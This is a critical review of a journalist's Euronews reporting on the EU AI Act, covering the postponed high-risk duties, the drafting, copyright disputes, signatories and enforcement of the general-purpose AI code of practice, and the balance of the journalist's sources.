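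By early November Fortune (2025) had relayed a Financial Times report on a draft that would soften the Act, and on 19 November the Commission proposed the delay as part of its Digital Omnibus. The proposal closely matched what Kroet's source had described. Once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, the high-risk duties would begin six months later for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would begin no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. One of the Commission's reasons for the delay was the late appointment of national authorities, which Kroet had reported on in May.

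Governments disliked that the start date would depend on a later Commission decision. *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they found the criteria unclear and the timing unpredictable. Some also asked what would happen if the amendment did not pass before the original deadline of August 2026.

Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to replace the conditional start with fixed dates. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, and the European Parliament (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case noted, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies, set out the new dates for its members.

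| Duties | Kroet's forecast, March 2024 | Act as adopted in 2024 | Law now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | May 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | Three years after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Three years after entry into force | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The company chiefs had asked for a two-year delay. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, but did not postpone the GPAI duties. They also used the amendment to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gave 2 December 2026 as the start date for these bans, a year before the first of the postponed high-risk rules.

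## The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The duties for general-purpose AI models began on schedule in August 2025, but the AI Act states them in general terms. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out that the Act requires some providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without specifying how. The code of practice supplies that detail. Kroet wrote at least 15 articles about the code for Euronews between January and August 2025.

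### Drafting, chapters and legal effect

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each from companies, researchers, campaigners, rightsholders and governments. Kroet usually reported about 1,000 participants. The European Commission later counted more than 1,400, as well as over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

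The final version contains 40 measures in three chapters, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out what a provider's copyright policy should contain. Both chapters are meant for all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Those companies must always examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

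Signing is voluntary, and a company can withdraw at any time. A signatory may use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether it follows the code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and access to its models.

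Kroet simplified the code's legal effect in her 1 August explainer, where she wrote that signatories "are deemed compliant with the AI Act". Signing the code does not make a company compliant, since the company can still break it. In her next sentence, Kroet correctly added that signatories would still have to comply with the law.

She also mentioned several times that the Commission could "formalise" the code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. This would give the code general validity across the EU, though national governments could block it by a qualified majority. The Commission had not taken that step by early 2026, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how it would decide. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, a member of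 Parliament had complained that the code seemed to excuse some providers from the Act's requirement to record energy use.

### The copyright dispute

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. In January 2025, 15 rightsholder organisations complained to Commissioner Virkkunen that the code's second draft weakened the lawful access condition. As Kroet reported in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (2025), the draft suggested that providers need only make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access. Officials involved in the drafting told her that the rules had to be abstract because they covered many sectors, from music to text, but this does not explain why the wording was weaker than the law.

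The third draft did not satisfy the rightsholders either. News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, said the copyright chapter had "gone from bad to worse". In May, ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus, president of an international confederation of authors' societies, told a parliamentary committee that the technology sector was driving proposals to weaken creative rights. Kroet covered the hearing in *'Thank you for the copyright'* (2025).

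The final code includes five copyright measures. One commits signatories to obeying robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated programs may visit. Marcelin and Apraxine note that robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright and that rightsholders find it too limited. But they also found that rightsholders had not agreed on a replacement, so the drafters had no obvious alternative.

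Kroet's background paragraphs sometimes blurred who objected to what. In several articles that summer she wrote that technology companies "as well as publishers and rights-holders" were concerned that the rules violated copyright law and restricted innovation. Rightsholders made the first complaint and technology companies the second, and they wanted opposite changes. The standfirst of the Ulvaeus article did distinguish them, describing criticism from both sides "albeit for different reasons".

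### The article of 8 May

Kroet published *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* six days after the experts missed the deadline for the final code. Most of its new information came from one unnamed official in the AI Office, who told her that US companies were "very proactive" and did not seem to be pulling back because of the change of administration.

This was the official's impression, and the official also stressed how important it was that companies sign. The US mission to the EU had already urged the Commission and several European governments in April not to adopt the draft as it stood, as Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Meta had said in February that it would not sign. Kroet included both facts, so her readers had some reason to doubt the official.

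Later events mostly support the official's account. Kroet reported in *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (2025) that Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had met a member of Virkkunen's staff later in May. Even Meta was still taking part, and the other five eventually signed. But according to the minutes she cited, the companies asked for a code "as simple as possible", enough time to carry it out, and no commitments beyond the Act. Fortune (2025) had reported in March that leading US AI companies were lobbying harder against parts of the Act. They were engaging with the code partly to limit it.

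Recalling the interview seven weeks later in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, Kroet wrote that "there was sense that" US companies were pulling back. The official had said there was no such sense, but a missing word reversed the meaning.

The official blamed the missed deadline on "a number of requests" to keep consultations open longer. Kroet did not report who made them. The drafting was already late in February, when she covered a delay of at least a month to the third draft in *Drafting of AI code of practice faces at least one month delay* (Kroet, 2025). According to the summary on Euronews, the experts needed that time to incorporate industry feedback. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the May delay came amid heavy criticism and "an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants". The official's explanation may therefore be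 true but incomplete, especially if some of the requests came from the companies doing the lobbying. Kroet also wrote that the final version was "planned" for 2 May, although the AI Act itself set that date.

Near the end, Kroet returned to a dispute over access that she had covered a week earlier in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". Model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, while other participants could do little in their workshops except vote for questions with emojis. The Commission replied that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels".

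The Commission's timetable contradicts the second half of that reply. When the Commission published the second draft, it announced working group meetings for the week of 13 January 2025 and a separate workshop for model providers the following week. Instead of denying any difference in treatment, the Commission could have defended the separate workshops on legal grounds, because the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society a supporting role.

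In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more serious charge that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, so he knew the institution well, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no document for the exclusive access. The meetings are better supported. Besides the one in May, Kroet reported one between Google and Virkkunen's staff on 27 June.

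It is harder to establish whether this access weakened the code. Seven members of Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected in March that the third draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI*. That change fits the campaigners' account but does not prove who caused it. The companies' trade association, CCIA Europe, still called the final code a disproportionate burden, so they did not get everything they wanted.

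Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that in June the same two groups had complained to the Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera, two of the three organisations that shared the contract to support the drafting. Wavestone was helping French companies introduce Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which sells generative AI services. The Commission's tender had barred conflicting interests that could harm the work. These business ties gave the groups grounds to complain, but the article included no response from the firms and no evidence that either had changed the text. Its headline nevertheless presented both the conflict and the influence as facts, qualified only by the words "Ombudsman complaint" at the end.

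The third contractor was the Centre for European Policy Studies, which was not accused in the complaint. Kroet quoted one of its researchers in her August explainer without mentioning the contract. The omission matters little because he spoke about national enforcement rather than the code.

### The grace period

By late June the Commission was trying to persuade companies to sign the code. Citing an internal document, Kroet reported that the AI Office would hold a workshop on the code that would cover the "benefits of signing". CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* gave the dates as 2 and 3 July.

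The companies wanted more time, and at the 27 June meeting Google asked about a grace period because the code would appear only shortly before the duties began. On 2 July, *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* (Kroet, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was considering one for signatories. MLex had published a more definite report a day earlier, *AI model providers signing EU code of practice to get grace period* (Bertuzzi, 2025), based on a presentation stating that signatories would benefit from a grace period. A source also gave Kroet 10 July as a possible publication date for the code, and the Commission published it that day.

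The Commission's public statements were confusing. On 3 July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that the end of 2025 was under consideration for implementing the code. A day later he told reporters that there was no grace period. On 10 July a source told Kroet that signatories would not have to comply fully by 2 August.

The Commission's later guidance largely reconciles these accounts. The legal duties applied to new models whether or not the provider had signed the code, so Regnier was right that the law contained no pause for signatories. But Kroet's sources were also right that signatories would get time to adapt. For the year before it could impose fines, the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and not to "reproach them for violating the AI Act". The guidance does not mention the end-of-2025 date.

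### Signing only part of the code

In the 8 May article, Kroet also raised the possibility of companies committing to only some parts of the code. The official said this had "not been put on the table yet", and that such companies would have to meet their other obligations "in a different way". Two months later, on the day the code was published, she reported that it was still unclear whether companies could sign only part of it.

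Before the duties began, the Commission issued guidance that allowed companies to opt out of whole chapters of the code, but they then lost its benefits for the duties those chapters cover. On 31 July, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The company therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, much as the official had told Kroet in May.

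Meta refused to sign any part of the code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the company's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, who said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission answers that a voluntary code cannot add obligations. This is legally correct, but Meta's objection has some practical force because the Commission suggests that non-signatories measure themselves against the code.

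Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Kroet reported the first list of signatories on 1 August, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). She named Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Anthropic had also signed. She wrote that providers with a model already on the market "needed to sign before 1 August", but the Commission had only asked them to do so and had set no deadline.

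The number of full signatories fell from 28 in April 2026 to 21 by September, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Eight were no longer listed, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, and one had been added. The large US signatories all remained, and xAI was still listed separately for its one chapter. Meta was absent, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

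### Enforcement from August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI duties. It can now demand information, examine models, order their withdrawal from the market and impose fines. A year earlier, Kroet correctly reported the maximum fine for GPAI providers. But she placed it directly after a sentence about national authorities and did not mention the one-year wait before enforcement, so a reader could easily have concluded that those authorities could fine OpenAI or Google the next day.

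Bertuzzi, by then writing for Euronews, covered the start of enforcement in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* He wrote that the AI Office has limited resources, competes with companies for specialists, and plans to rely partly on outside scientists and AI safety firms. The Irish lawmaker Michael McNamara warned him that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests.

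There was also disagreement about which risks should come first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology urged the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, at the expense of fundamental rights. She had raised a related concern in July 2025, telling Kroet that the final code "stops short of requiring their in-depth assessment and mitigation in all cases" (*EU's AI Code ready for companies to sign next week*, Kroet, 2025). The article did not explain which risks "their" referred to, but she probably meant risks to fundamental rights, which are not among the four that the code requires companies to examine every time.

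### Whom she quoted, and on what

Thirteen of Kroet's bylined articles on the code, published between 28 January and 1 August 2025, give a fair picture of her sources. The table counts the articles in which she cited a particular person, organisation or document from each group, including statements she repeated from earlier articles but not general references such as "publishers are concerned".

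| Group | Articles citing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Commission officials and documents | 11 |
| Companies and their executives | 10 |
| Campaign, consumer and digital rights groups | 4 |
| Rightsholders | 3 |
| Members of the European Parliament | 0 |
| AI safety researchers | 0 |

In the two articles without an identifiable Commission source, from 10 and 14 July, Kroet relied on people "familiar with" the matter and did not name their employers. She did not quote any of the 13 experts by name.

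All 13 articles mention both copyright and timing. Two were mainly about copyright, with at least half their paragraphs on it. Three were mainly about timing, and covered the grace period, the company chiefs' request for a pause, and the approval date. None of the 13 mentions a catastrophic risk such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of human control, and the term "systemic risk" appears in only one, in a list of the code's topics. Readers would have learned a good deal about who opposed the code but very little about what its longest-debated safety rules were meant to prevent.

 

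This partly reflects the news available to report. Rightsholders and companies were sending letters and holding meetings that a reporter could cover, while the safety chapter applied to only a few providers. When Bertuzzi discussed weapons and loss of control in Euronews a year later, he could point to recent incidents involving Anthropic and OpenAI models. The count covers 13 news articles and does not show what Kroet herself thinks of these risks.

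Agence Europe covered much the same events in 2025, including the delays, the copyright complaints, the US letter, the campaigners' report and the companies' hesitation over signing. The clearest difference is that it also covered the lawmakers' March letter about the third draft, which none of the 13 Kroet articles mentions. The sample contains no articles from February or March, though, so she may have covered the letter then.
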